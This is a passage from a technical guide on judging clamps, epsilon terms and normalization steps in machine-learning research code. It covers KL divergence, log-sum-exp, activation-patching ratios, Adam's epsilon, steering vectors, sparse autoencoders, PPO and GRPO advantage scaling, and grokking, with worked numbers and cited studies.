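For rates of 1 and 1.0001, this gives 5.0e-9 in fp32, within about 0.2% of the true value, while the original formula gives 0. The subtraction still loses accuracy as x shrinks, so Yang and colleagues replace it near zero with a series that begins with x²/(2 + x).

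For two language-model outputs, they start from the logits. If w_j is log(p_j/q_j), computed from the differences between the logits, then

```
KL = Σ q_j · (w_j · e^(w_j) − e^(w_j) + 1)
```

This equals the usual formula when both sets of probabilities add up to 1, but every term is zero or positive, so large terms of opposite sign no longer have to cancel. For small w_j, the code evaluates the bracket as the series w_j²/2 + w_j³/3 + … to avoid cancellation inside the bracket.

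Rewriting the formulas removed more than 97% of the significant errors without higher precision. A stricter version, which works in fp64 and rounds once at the end, left no significant errors in 7.2 million test cases. Repairing `F.kl_div` while still feeding it 16-bit probabilities helped much less. For two 8-bit versions of Qwen, at least 96% of the per-token divergences were still off by 1% or more.

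The accurate versions are slower. On a GPU, the rewritten formulas took 2.4 to 5.9 times as long as PyTorch's for five common families and 54 to 116 times as long for the beta distribution. The calculation from logits took 3 to 22 times as long. At the largest size tested, with 16-bit logits, it took 72 milliseconds instead of 3.2. Yang and colleagues had not optimized any of this code.

The reported error rates come from a sample that deliberately contains many tiny divergences, and several of the experiments are synthetic. In a number of realistic settings, the choice of formula changed nothing measurable. These include distilling a language model from a start slightly different from the teacher and controlling the learning rate in reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, the true gradient is far larger than the false one. The errors matter mainly when the divergence itself is the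 result, as in an evaluation, a ranking, a threshold on small values, or many interpretability measurements.

### Removing, replacing or keeping a clamp

To decide what to do with a clamp, a reviewer needs to know where the out-of-range values come from. Looking at a few dozen of these values before the clamp changes them is often enough.

A clamp should be removed if the values it limits are valid, like the large activations that steering produces in the worked example. If a later step then overflows, the researcher can run that step in fp32. Clamps on individual noisy measurements should also be removed, because the average is unbiased only if it includes the negative values that noise produces. A clamp that hides a bug, such as probabilities passed in place of log-probabilities, should be removed once the bug is fixed.

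If rounding inside a formula produces the out-of-range values, the formula needs replacing. The ready-made functions `logsigmoid` and `log_softmax` give log-probabilities without a clamp on the probability, and converting logits to fp32 or fp64 before the softmax gives an adequate KL divergence in most experiments. Rewriting the KL formula is worth the effort when the divergences are extremely small or when training starts from identical models.

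A clamp can stay if its limit is part of the experiment's definition. For example, a researcher testing whether tiny changes to an image fool a classifier may limit each pixel's change to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A clamp can also stay if valid results overshoot a mathematical limit only by rounding error. The repaired exponential formula ends with a clamp at zero, which is harmless because the result is accurate before clamping.

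In that last case, the code should reject anything too far out of range to be rounding error and count what remains, here with the `record` function from the earlier counter:

```python
low = kl.min().item()
if not low >= -1e-6:                     # this form also catches NaN
    raise ValueError(f"KL of {low} is not rounding error")
record("kl clamp", condition, kl < 0)
kl = kl.clamp(min=0)
```

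The US Environmental Protection Agency applies a similar check to air-pollution data. Its database accepts slightly negative readings but rejects those below a minimum that depends on the instrument (EPA, 2017). An instrument with a detection limit of 2 parts per billion may report values down to −2, and one with a limit of 0.5 only down to −0.5. Some of these minimums were too strict and left gaps in the data, which led to requests to lower them. The tolerance in the code can also be too strict. A limit of −1e-6 suits fp32 formulas whose terms are close to 1, but ordinary fp16 rounding would constantly exceed it.

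Neither the check nor the counter can detect an error that leaves the result positive, such as the 0.31 in the beta example. For a clamp on a KL divergence, the reviewer should therefore also recompute a sample of values, including some of the smallest, from the logits in fp64.

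## Judging an epsilon term

An epsilon term affects every calculation, by an amount that depends on its size relative to the value it is added to. For example, adding 1e-8 has a negligible effect on a probability of 0.1, but it is 10,000 times larger than a probability of 1e-12.

### Inside a logarithm

Adding ε to a probability p changes its logarithm by

```
log(p + ε) − log(p) = log(1 + ε/p)
```

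When code computes log(p + ε) in place of log(p), the error is 0.01 if p is 100 times ε, 0.69 if p equals ε, and 4.6 if p is a hundredth of ε. The error always makes the loss −log(p) too low.

An epsilon term inside the logarithm of a loss can shrink the measured difference between conditions. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 1e-6 in one condition and 1e-10 in the other. The true losses are 13.8 and 23.0, a difference of 9.2. With ε = 1e-8, the losses become 13.8 and 18.4, so the measured difference is 4.6, half the true one.

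The term also caps the logarithm's derivative at 1/ε. Unlike a clamp, it never sets the gradient to exactly zero, but it can shrink it almost to zero. For the sigmoid in the clamp example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score z becomes −(1 − p)·p/(p + ε). With ε = 1e-8, this is −0.17 at z = −20 and about −4e-10 at z = −40. Without the term, it would be about −1 at both scores.

An epsilon term is harmless in an entropy, −Σ p·log(p). An outcome with p = 0 should contribute nothing, but the computer multiplies zero by minus infinity and gets NaN. Using p·log(p + ε) avoids the NaN and changes each outcome's contribution by at most ε. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ε = 1e-8, the total error is at most 0.0005.

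### The depth-estimation study

Kim, Jang and Kim (2023), in *Analysis of NaN Divergence in Training Monocular Depth Estimation Model*, examined networks that predict the distance to every pixel from a single image and whose training often ended in a NaN loss. Many of these networks compute depth with a sigmoid and compare the logarithms of predicted and true depth. In fp32, PyTorch's sigmoid returned 6.05e-39 for an input of −88 and exactly 0 for −89. The zero made the logarithm infinite and the loss NaN.

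In simulations, every ε from 1 down to 1e-24 prevented the NaN, but larger values shrank the gradient. At 7.0e-46 and below, the NaN returned because fp32 rounds such small numbers to zero. Some published implementations used 1e-3 or 1e-6, but Kim and colleagues recommend 1e-24 instead.

The next test was to train a full model on driving and indoor images, with ε = 0 and with ε = 1e-24. The loss became NaN without the epsilon term when the last layer's initial weights were too widely spread, but no run with the term produced a NaN. The best indoor accuracy hardly changed, rising from 93.52% to 93.61% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. These runs did not include 1e-3 or 1e-6, so the case for 1e-24 over those values rests on the simulated gradients.

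In the same runs, an epsilon term turned an obvious failure into a silent one. On indoor images with an initial spread of 5, training without the term gave NaN. Training with the term finished, but only 31% of pixels were within the accuracy limit. With a spread of 10, the figure was 27%.

The logarithm was only one of three causes of NaN that Kim and colleagues found. Another was a square root taken over the whole loss D. Its derivative, 1/(2√D), grows without limit as the loss approaches zero. An epsilon term helps only inside the root. The derivative of √(D + ε) is at most 1/(2√ε), but adding ε outside the root leaves the derivative unchanged. Kim and colleagues suggest removing the root if NaNs appear late in training.

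### Constants that rounding removes

Much larger constants disappear in 16-bit formats. The smallest positive number in fp16 is about 6.0e-8, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. So `log(p + 1e-8)` still returns minus infinity at p = 0 in fp16. A constant that doesn't round to zero can still be too small for a denominator. Dividing 1 by 1e-6 gives a million, which overflows in fp16.

In fp32, 1e-8 is a valid number, but rounding removes it when it is added to 1. This is usually harmless, since a denominator of 1 needs no protection. It matters if a later step subtracts the 1 again:

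```python
torch.log(1 + 1e-8 - p)      # at p = 1: minus infinity
torch.log(1 - p + 1e-8)      # at p = 1: -18.4
```

*DeepStability*, by Kloberdanz and colleagues, includes a repair that moves an epsilon term to the end of a sum, because the term did not prevent underflow in its original position.

### Rewriting the logarithm

An older debugging case shows why an epsilon term is often the second-best repair. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, tested a debugging tool on faulty TensorFlow programs from Stack Overflow. In one program, a hand-written loss multiplied each label t by log(y), where y was the predicted probability, which gave NaN when both t and y were 0. The user was advised to add an epsilon term. Ben Braiek and Khomh consider TensorFlow's built-in loss more appropriate, because it works from the logits and is numerically stable.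 Two professional engineers who used the tool missed this fault, which appeared only occasionally, and changed a sum to an average instead.

In another program, the last layer had no sigmoid, so the loss took logarithms of raw scores. A raw score can be negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is NaN with or without a tiny ε. If adding an epsilon term doesn't remove a NaN, the reviewer should check whether the logarithm's input is a probability.

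A stable loss avoids computing the probability at all. The logarithm of a softmax probability is x_i − log Σ e^(x_j), where the x's are the logits. If m is the largest logit, taking e^m out of the sum gives the *log-sum-exp* identity:

```
log Σ e^(x_j) = m + log Σ e^(x_j − m)
```

For logits of −1000, −1001 and −1002, all three exponentials underflow to zero in fp32, so taking the logarithm of their sum directly gives minus infinity. Adding an epsilon of 1e-8 to the sum changes the result to −18.4, which is still wrong. Subtracting the largest logit before exponentiating and adding it back after the logarithm gives the correct value, −1000 + log(1 + e^(−1) + e^(−2)) = −999.59. As with softmax, the subtraction keeps the sum at 1 or more, so the logarithm needs no epsilon.

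The order of the remaining subtractions also affects accuracy. Kloberdanz and colleagues recommend computing (x_i − m) − log(…) instead of x_i − (m + log(…)). Near 1,000, neighboring fp16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If x_i and m are both 1000 and the logarithm is 0.41, the second version rounds 1000.41 to 1000.5 and returns −0.5, while the first returns −0.41.

When x is tiny, computing log(1 + x) loses digits of x that no epsilon term can restore. In fp32, 1 + 1e-7 becomes 1.00000012, which makes the logarithm 19% too large. For x = 1e-8, the sum rounds to 1 and the logarithm is zero. `log1p(x)` works from x directly, in effect using the series x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …, and is accurate for both values.

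PyTorch has ready-made replacements for the common cases:

| Code with an epsilon term | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `log(softmax(x) + eps)` | `log_softmax(x)` |
| `log(sigmoid(z) + eps)` | `logsigmoid(z)` |
| `log(1 - sigmoid(z) + eps)` | `logsigmoid(-z)` |
| `log(exp(x).sum() + eps)` | `logsumexp(x)` |
| `p * log(p + eps)` | `xlogy(p, p)` |

Rewriting the formula was the most common repair in *DeepStability*. Developers raised the precision or changed a variable's type in 59 of the 252 code changes, and switched to a different algorithm in 43. In another 26, they loosened a test's tolerance or ignored a failed test or an exception.

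Rewriting the formula doesn't help if the data really do give a zero. If a model gives a certain answer in 0 of 50 samples, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. An ε of 1e-8 makes the logarithm −18.4 and an ε of 1e-3 makes it −6.9, so the constant determines the result. The researcher should choose a smoothing method and describe it, or report the counts.

### In a denominator

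Code that scales a vector to unit length can protect the division in two ways. It can add ε to the length, or it can divide by whichever is larger, the length or ε. For a vector of length 1e-6, the results are:

| ε | Length after adding ε | Length after taking the larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1e-6 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1e-5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Adding ε to the length before dividing makes every normalized vector too short, and the effect is largest for vectors that were short to begin with. Dividing by the larger of the length and ε changes the result only for vectors shorter than ε, so it is more accurate and makes the affected vectors easier to count. Neither version gives a useful result once ε is well above the lengths in the data.

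With two vectors, the result also depends on what the limit applies to. The stable cosine similarity in *DeepStability* applies it to the product of the two lengths. If two parallel vectors each have length 1e-5, that product is 1e-10. With ε = 1e-8, the function divides 1e-10 by 1e-8 and returns 0.01 instead of 1. Applying the limit to each length separately gives the correct answer.

### A patching score

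Lengths can't be negative, but other denominators can, and adding a positive constant to a negative one can make the problem worse. *Activation patching*, a method for finding which internal values of a model produce a behavior, has a denominator that can be negative.

The method needs two prompts that differ in one detail. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count letters, uses "The number of a's in apple is" as the clean prompt and puts "ada" in place of "apple" for the corrupted one. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the model's internal values, then runs the corrupted prompt with one of those values substituted in. The score measures how far the output moves back toward the clean result:

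```
score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
```

Each term is the same measurement from a different run, often the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. A score of 0 means the substitution had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching in this direction tests whether the substituted values are sufficient for the behavior, while patching corrupted values into the clean run tests whether they are necessary.

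If the two prompts give nearly the same output, the denominator is close to zero, and a coding assistant may add an epsilon term to it. Suppose the corrupted run gives 0.5000, the clean run 0.4901 and the patched run 0.5050. The numerator is 0.005 and the denominator is −0.0099, so the score is −0.505. With ε = 0.01, the denominator becomes 0.0001 and the score becomes 50. If the original denominator had been exactly −0.01, the epsilon term would have caused the division by zero it was meant to prevent.

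One such pair can dominate an average. If the other 99 pairs each score 0.5, the mean of all 100 is 0.995, which looks like almost complete restoration.

Negative and small denominators both occur in real data. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) uses the same ratio to judge how well part of a model reproduces the whole model's answer to one question. On one multiple-choice question, the model's score was 0.17 for the original and 0.39 for the corrupted version, so the denominator was −0.22. On another, the denominator was only 0.12, and the ratio was 2.15, where 1 is perfect.

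Even without an epsilon term, the −0.505 in the example means little, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) proves that dividing a bound on the intervention error by the size of the difference gives a bound on the score's error. The differences in its main experiment ranged from 0.24 to 3.18, so an error of 0.05 would shift the score by up to 0.21 at the smallest difference and 0.016 at the largest. The paper also notes that the score is undefined when the difference is zero, and that putting a floor under the denominator defines a different statistic. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) likewise concludes that extremely poor scores on single examples often come from how the ratio is defined, not from faults in the circuit.

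Published code also contains such safeguards. The appendix of *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) gives code for a metric whose denominator is a difference. The code takes the absolute value of this difference and replaces it with 1 if it is exactly zero, so a difference of 0.000001 passes unchanged. The absolute value is there to stop the search from rewarding wrong answers, but it also makes complete restoration score −1 whenever the difference is negative. Readers can work this out because the paper includes both the code and the reason for the absolute value.

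Leaving out pairs with a small difference is usually better than adding a constant:

```python
gap = clean - corrupted
keep = gap.abs() >= 0.05                  # limit chosen in advance
record("small gap", condition, ~keep)
score = ((patched - corrupted)[keep] / gap[keep]).mean()
```

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) uses this limit on a probe's confidence and reports that it removed 20.1% of the measurements. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) kept 229 of 256 pairs in one task. The right limit depends on the units of the measurement. The excluded pairs are the ones on which the model barely distinguishes the two prompts. Because they are not a random sample, the write-up should give the excluded share for each condition.

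Other methods keep every pair. Dividing the sum of the numerators by the sum of the differences gives little weight to pairs with small differences. If the 99 ordinary pairs in the example have numerators of 1 and differences of 2, the result for all 100 is 0.50. This method fails if positive and negative differences cancel. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids division by checking whether the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one, but this loses information about the size of the effect. Wu and Barez measure the distance from the full model's result, divide by the absolute difference and clamp the score between 0 and 1 as part of the published definition.

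*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) instead clips extreme values to the 5th and 95th percentiles. This stops one pair from dominating the result, but the unreliable ratios still count toward it.

Whatever the method, readers need to know how large the differences were. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports an average difference of 10 to 13 logits, so an epsilon term of 0.01 would change the score by only about 0.1%.

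### The epsilon term in Adam

Recent tests of sensitivity to ε mostly concern the Adam optimizer, which trains many probes as well as large models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. With learning rate α, it changes the weight by

```
change = −α · m / (√v + ε)
```

If ε is much smaller than √v, the division cancels the gradient's scale, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. If ε is much larger, each weight changes by roughly −α·m/ε, so weights with small gradients hardly move.

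In language-model training, the choice among ordinary values of ε makes little difference. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found similar results for every ε tested from 1e-6 down to 1e-15. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), values from 1e-10 to 1e-6 changed the loss by less than 0.07 at the best learning rate. At 1e-4, however, the loss rose by 0.10 in a network of width 256 and by 0.30 in one of width 1,024. Comparing the two widths at that setting would therefore bias the result against the wider network by 0.20. *Don't be lazy* (2025) proposes scaling ε down as networks become wider and deeper, so that it stays in proportion to √v.

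Making ε smaller eventually stops helping. In *A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε*, Kyo (2026) trained Adam to reconstruct a matrix from measurements that captured some of its rows only faintly. An exponent controlled how faint these rows were, and Kyo recorded the value at which Adam began to fail. In 64-bit precision, this threshold rose from 2.0 at ε = 1e-2 to 4.7 at 1e-6 and 5.3 at 1e-8, then stayed at 5.4 for 1e-10 and 1e-12. Kyo attributes the plateau to Adam's own oscillations, which keep √v from falling further, and found that a lower learning rate reduces this floor. The experiments involved no neural networks, so the exact values may not carry over to them.

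Setting ε to zero is unsafe in the usual formula. In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026), standard Adam produced NaNs at ε = 0 in all three settings tested on a small language model. A variant of Adam gave finite losses at ε = 0, but only after the researchers rewrote the formula to cancel a common factor before dividing. As with logarithms, the rewrite removed the need for the constant.

A small ε can also amplify numerical noise. In the distillation test described earlier, the false gradient was about 5e-8. If m and √v are both that size, Adam takes 83% of a full step with ε = 1e-8 but only 5% with ε = 1e-6.

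For a probe trained with PyTorch's Adam, a reviewer can compare ε with `opt.state[w]["exp_avg_sq"].sqrt()`, where `w` is a weight tensor. If most of its entries are at least 100 times ε, then ε changes the updates to those weights by at most about 1%.

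## Judging a normalization step

Normalization always discards information, so a reviewer has to check whether the experiment needed what was lost. The common forms discard different things, and each makes some different inputs look identical:

| Step | Discards | Two inputs that give the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Divide a vector by its length | Magnitude | (1, 2) and (10, 20) |
| Subtract the mean | Offset | (1, 2, 3) and (101, 102, 103) |
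| Subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation | Offset and spread | (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) |

The effect also depends on which values the code normalizes with the same mean or standard deviation. Subtracting one mean for the whole experiment keeps the difference between two conditions, while subtracting each condition's own mean removes it. The same line, `x - x.mean(0)`, can do either, depending on what `x` contains.

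The published evidence on normalization covers methods and code that people wrote, so it shows how such a step can affect a result but not how often an AI assistant adds one.

### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is the direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior. To find one, researchers usually run the model on pairs of examples with and without the behavior they want to change, then average the differences between the activations.

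Dividing the average difference vector by its length discards how well the pairs agreed. Suppose two behaviors have ten pairs each, and every pair gives a difference of length 10. If all ten differences for the first behavior point the same way, their average has length 10. If six for the second behavior point one way and four point the opposite way, their average has length 2. After normalization both averages have length 1, and a researcher who multiplies them by 10 pushes the second behavior five times as hard as its raw average would. An experiment comparing how well the two behaviors respond to steering then partly measures this rescaling.

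*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same cancellation. Comparing the lengths of the individual differences with the length of their average distinguishes datasets where steering works well from those where it works badly. The size of the separation between positive and negative examples is a poor guide by itself, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between it and steering success across 50 behaviors. A researcher who normalizes should therefore save both the individual lengths and the length of the average.

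An assistant may also rescale the activations after adding the vector to keep them at their usual length. If an activation has length 10 and the researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the sum has length 14.1. Scaling it back to 10 shrinks the added part from 10 to 7.1, so the intervention is weaker than its stated strength.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested how activation length affects steering for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven language models. They fixed the angle between each activation and the steering direction and varied only the length. This hardly changed the steering effect but changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. At the strongest setting, activations 20% longer than the originals gave the lowest perplexity in every test, and a modest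 increase in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. Restoring activations to their original length can therefore make strong steering look more damaging than it needs to be. The experiment used one random seed and two splits of the data.

### Linear probes and comparisons between models

In the same study, Aparin and Gaintseva tested normalization by training one linear probe on raw activations, another on activations scaled to unit length, and a third on the length alone. The unit-length probes did about as well as the raw ones, and the length-only probes stayed near chance, so for the concepts they tested, scaling to unit length discarded almost nothing that a probe could use. A researcher studying another concept can repeat the length-only test with little effort, and if that probe beats chance, the normalization is removing evidence.

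Many probe scripts instead standardize each activation dimension, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that this doesn't change whether a linear probe with a bias term can separate two classes, since the probe's weights and bias can undo the scaling. Standardizing can still change which probe training finds, especially if training is short or penalizes large weights.

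The argument also requires standardizing all the data with the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose a probe trained on plain prompts reads one activation, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on those prompts, and steering raises it by 2. If the code standardizes the steered cases with the training statistics, the probe receives values around 2. If it uses the steered cases' own mean, the probe receives values around 0, and steering appears to have had no effect.

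Normalizing over too broad a set can leave in an offset that should have been removed. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, traces an earlier finding by the same author to such an offset. Image networks with random weights had seemed to match brain activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than trained networks did. The analysis checked whether the pairs of images that produced similar responses in a network also did so in the brain.

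The original study normalized each point in the brain scans over all 9,840 trials. But the 720 images in the comparison came from a single session per person, so a response pattern common to that session remained in the data. Which network won depended on this choice of normalization. Removing the common pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005 on a correlation scale. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the untrained network led in 5, the trained one led in 9, and 14 were inconclusive. In a second dataset, the untrained network led in only one of 28 analyses, and that analysis had not removed the common pattern.

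### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope individual features match recognizable concepts. In the standard design, a feature's score is proportional to the activation's length times the cosine of the angle between the activation and the feature, so a long activation can trigger a feature even when their directions match poorly.

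Most current language models normalize activations before each layer, so the layers mostly ignore the activations' length. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found that swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. They then multiplied the cosine by the length raised to an exponent a, where a = 1 gives the standard score and a = 0 ignores length, and learned a during training. In Qwen3-8B, a settled at about 0.26. The best single feature's accuracy at recognizing a labeled concept rose from 66.7% to 80.8%, and the autoencoder's reconstructions remained as accurate as before.

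In this case, discarding most of the magnitude improved the measurement. However, the standard score did better on sentiment by 3.5 percentage points, which suggests that magnitude carries information there. Ignoring magnitude completely also made training collapse, because the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation at its original magnitude.

Omitting a normalization step can also mislead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether layers with more extreme activations produce more features that never activate. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the correlation had the wrong sign (−0.61) when the researchers didn't first scale each token's activation vector to unit length. The layers with the worst outliers also had the most variation in vector length, which masked the relationship.

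The usual quality score for an autoencoder contains a normalization of its own. *Variance explained* is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. In some models, a few enormous activations put nearly all of that variance along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

```
share unexplained outside that direction ≈ share unexplained overall / (1 − w)
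```

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The overall score understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890. Feature rankings were also less reliable. In five strongly affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

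Small preprocessing choices change the denominator. Leaving out the first position of each text cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. If an assistant adds such a step partway through a project, scores before and after the change aren't comparable. Delisle and Tan instead remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred across runs.

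### Code-level choices in PPO and TRPO

Reinforcement learning researchers have known for years that small implementation details can account for a gain credited to an algorithm. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), both limit how far one update can change an agent's behavior. PPO does this by clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. PPO scored higher than TRPO on standard tasks, and many researchers credited the clipping.

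Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, listed nine extras in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. Several of them are normalizations or clamps:

- The code divided each reward by the standard deviation of a running, discounted sum of rewards.
- It rescaled the agent's observations to mean 0 and variance 1.
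- It clipped rewards and observations, usually to the range from −10 to 10.
- It scaled down the gradient whenever its overall length exceeded 0.5.

The other extras concerned the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule, the network's activation function, and clipping in the loss of the network that predicts future reward. Engstrom and colleagues then compared both algorithms with and without the extras on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, training at least 80 agents for each average score:

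| Task | PPO with extras | PPO without | TRPO with extras | TRPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

The conventional comparison is between PPO with the extras and TRPO without them, and PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the extras, PPO's lead falls to 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid. When neither has them, PPO trails by 56 on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. The extras therefore confound the conventional comparison and account for most of PPO's lead in it.

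PPO also did fairly well without its clipping step, scoring 2,867, 2,371 and 831 once the researchers had tuned the extras. On Humanoid, the KL divergence between successive versions of the agent tended to rise throughout training without the extras, but with them it peaked halfway and then fell.

The experiment shows the combined effect of the extras. Engstrom and colleagues could test every combination of only four: reward scaling, the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and the clipped loss. All except the clipped loss clearly mattered. The results don't isolate the effects of observation normalization or of clipping rewards and observations. TRPO with extras may also have benefited from an additional schedule and a search over which extras to use. A later study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, summarized in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), trained 250,000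 agents and found that three choices, including observation normalization, accounted for most of the variation in results.

### Dividing rewards by a group's standard deviation

PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which developers use to train language models to reason, avoids this by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing their rewards. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

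```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)
```

With two answers per group and ε = 1e-4, the division has this effect:

| Rewards | Distance from the mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about ±1 |
| 0.500 and 0.501 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | ±0.83 |

The second pair differs by a thousandth as much as the first, yet its advantages are only 17% smaller. If a grader's scores vary randomly by 0.001, training responds to that noise almost as strongly as to the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Only the epsilon term keeps the second pair below ±1. (These figures use NumPy's default standard deviation. PyTorch's default divides by n − 1 instead of n, which gives ±0.71 and ±0.62.)

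*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation of two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference, apart from the effect of the epsilon term. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would preserve the relative sizes of the differences. For example, if a batch held just two pairs, and the reward difference in one was about 1,000 times that in the other, the advantages could be ±1.41 and ±0.0014.

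The division also changes which questions get the most weight. When rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a question with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1%, so the division scales up the harder question's advantages about five times as much.

### The critique of R1-Zero-like training

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this uneven weighting a difficulty bias. The paper studies the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. The model's answers grew longer during training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason.

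Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth to another division in GRPO, which divides each answer's loss by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but 0.001 if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

To test this, they trained a small Qwen model on mathematics questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that omits both divisions. Answers grew longer under both methods as rewards rose, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. But GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward gains slowed, and Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers on the test questions without losing accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO omits both divisions, the comparison can't separate their effects, although the division by length is the more direct explanation for a change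 in length.

Liu and colleagues also found the division by answer length in five open-source implementations of PPO, whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every text fills a fixed-length context and dividing by that constant only improves numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same division changes what the model learns. A coding assistant that reuses a familiar loss function could easily make the same mistake.

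Bereket and Leskovec (2025) later found another problem with dividing by the standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, they trained a language model to predict the probability that disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. Predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

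Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and the model samples two predictions, 70% and 80%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The 80% prediction scores 0.13 higher than the 70% prediction when the event occurs and 0.41 lower when it doesn't, so the 70% prediction scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes both gaps the same size. The 80% prediction then gets an advantage of about +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training pushes the model toward overconfidence.

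Other replies treat the division as a choice of objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how GRPO, for large groups, in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. On that scale, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Someone who wants a model to start making progress on hard problems might prefer that, but the formula gives the same extra weight to problems the model almost always solves.

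Removing the division doesn't make the advantages unbiased, either. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A hard question therefore affects training only when the model happens to get at least one answer right. With a true success rate of 5% and groups of eight, the groups that affect training have an average success rate of 15%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

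### Softmax and stalled learning

Softmax is also a normalization, since it divides each exponential by the sum of them all. Rounding in that sum explains two puzzles about *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly.

On small training sets, grokking often fails to happen without a technique such as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this to rounding. Once a network has memorized its training set, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its logits. Eventually the correct logit is so far ahead that adding the other exponentials to the softmax sum no longer changes the result. The loss then rounds to exactly zero, and so does the gradient for the correct answer. In fp32, this happens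 when the correct logit exceeds the log of the other exponentials' sum by about 16.6, because e^(−16.6) is about 6e-8, the unit roundoff.

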